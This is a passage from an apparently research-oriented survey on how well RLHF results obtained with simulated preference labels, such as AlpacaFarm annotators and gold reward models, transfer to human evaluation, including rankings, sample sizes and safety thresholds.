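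If the requirement were a win rate of at least 50%, no method in the table would meet it in simulation. With people, PPO would meet it, and best-of-1,024 would barely meet it, with a standard error of 1.8 points. A simulation can therefore rank methods almost perfectly and still be wrong about which ones meet a threshold. The model fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations uses no preference labels, so the 7.6-point gap between its simulated and human win rates comes entirely from the judges.

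The trained policies also transferred to human evaluation less well than the ranking did. People gave the PPO model trained on simulated labels a win rate of 43%, slightly below the 44% of the model it started from. The model trained on real preferences reached 55%, and the one trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt reached 50%.

That single prompt agreed with people slightly more often than the pool of simulated annotators did, but was much more consistent than people are. With its labels, optimising the fitted reward for longer never appeared to do harm. With human labels and with the noisier simulation, the win rate rose and then fell. Choosing a simulator only by how often it agrees with people would have favoured the single prompt, which did not reproduce this decline.

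These experiments all involve one criterion. They provide little evidence about constraint violation, which can depend on errors that barely affect a ranking.

### Learned models in place of people

Another approach treats a large reward model as the truth. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a "gold" model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters were trained on those labels. The labels always favoured the response with the higher gold score, because drawing them randomly gave noisier results. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Its formula relates performance to the amount of preference data and the distance from the reference policy, and fits the results with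 an $R^2$ of 97% to 99%.

This design would suit constrained RLHF because an experimenter with a gold model for each criterion could measure suboptimality and constraint violation on generated text, instead of on a table of 10 responses per prompt. But the close fit is for errors measured against the gold model, and people may disagree with that model.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) argues that using a large simulator improves the chance that results will carry over to people. Its simulated annotator uses a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, while the policies are much smaller, with 9 billion parameters. The simulated choices are so complex that the policies can't easily represent them, which may also be true of human choices. This addresses the assumption of simple features, but not the assumptions of the noise formula or a single reward, because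 the simulator still turns two scores into a Bradley–Terry probability.

Direct comparisons with people have been encouraging but small. In *RLHS* (2025), a language model picked the same store as the majority of 30 participants in all ten shopping scenarios. With only ten scenarios, the true match rate could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence, and a majority vote gives the same result whether people split 16 to 14 or 30 to 0. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found only a small difference in performance between training on simulated ratings and on ratings from eight people. But those people often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar true returns, so similar performance on a task is weak evidence that two sets of labels reflect the same preferences.

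### Which results carry over

A simulation gives an experimenter access to the true rewards and lets them change one assumption at a time and repeat the test cheaply. At the prices in *AlpacaFarm*, human labels for training and evaluating on 59 new datasets would cost about $190,000. Labels from AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators would cost about $4,000, and labels from a Bradley–Terry formula would cost almost nothing.

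Failures in simulation that come from the algebra or the solver usually also occur with human preferences. If a method violates the constraint when the rewards are known exactly, or its bound fails when every assumption holds, using human labels won't fix it. The step size at which a solver starts to cycle may change, because it depends on the spread of the fitted rewards. Success in simulation is less likely to carry over, because drawing labels from the same formula the method fits removes most of the errors that could make it fail.

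Methods sometimes rank the same under simulated preferences as under people's, as in *AlpacaFarm*, but *Sign-SZPO* shows that changing the link function can reverse the order of the top two. An experimenter can repeat the comparison with random mistakes, a different link function and annotators who disagree. A ranking that holds in all of these tests is more believable, particularly if the gaps between methods are large.

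Sample sizes estimated from simulated preferences are less reliable. The results of Christiano and colleagues suggest doubling the synthetic label count as a first guess at the number of human labels needed for similar robot tasks, but the method may fail altogether, as it did on Qbert. They also scored policies by average reward, and a constrained method can reach a good average reward while still violating a constraint in a way that more labels won't fix.

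Of the results from simulated preferences, safety levels transfer least well to real people. A simulated violation of 0.01 means the method came close to a threshold on a scale the experimenter defined. With real people, the zero point, the noise and the choice of annotators can each change the result by much more than 0.01. A claim that a particular model is safe enough therefore requires human judgements of that model's responses.
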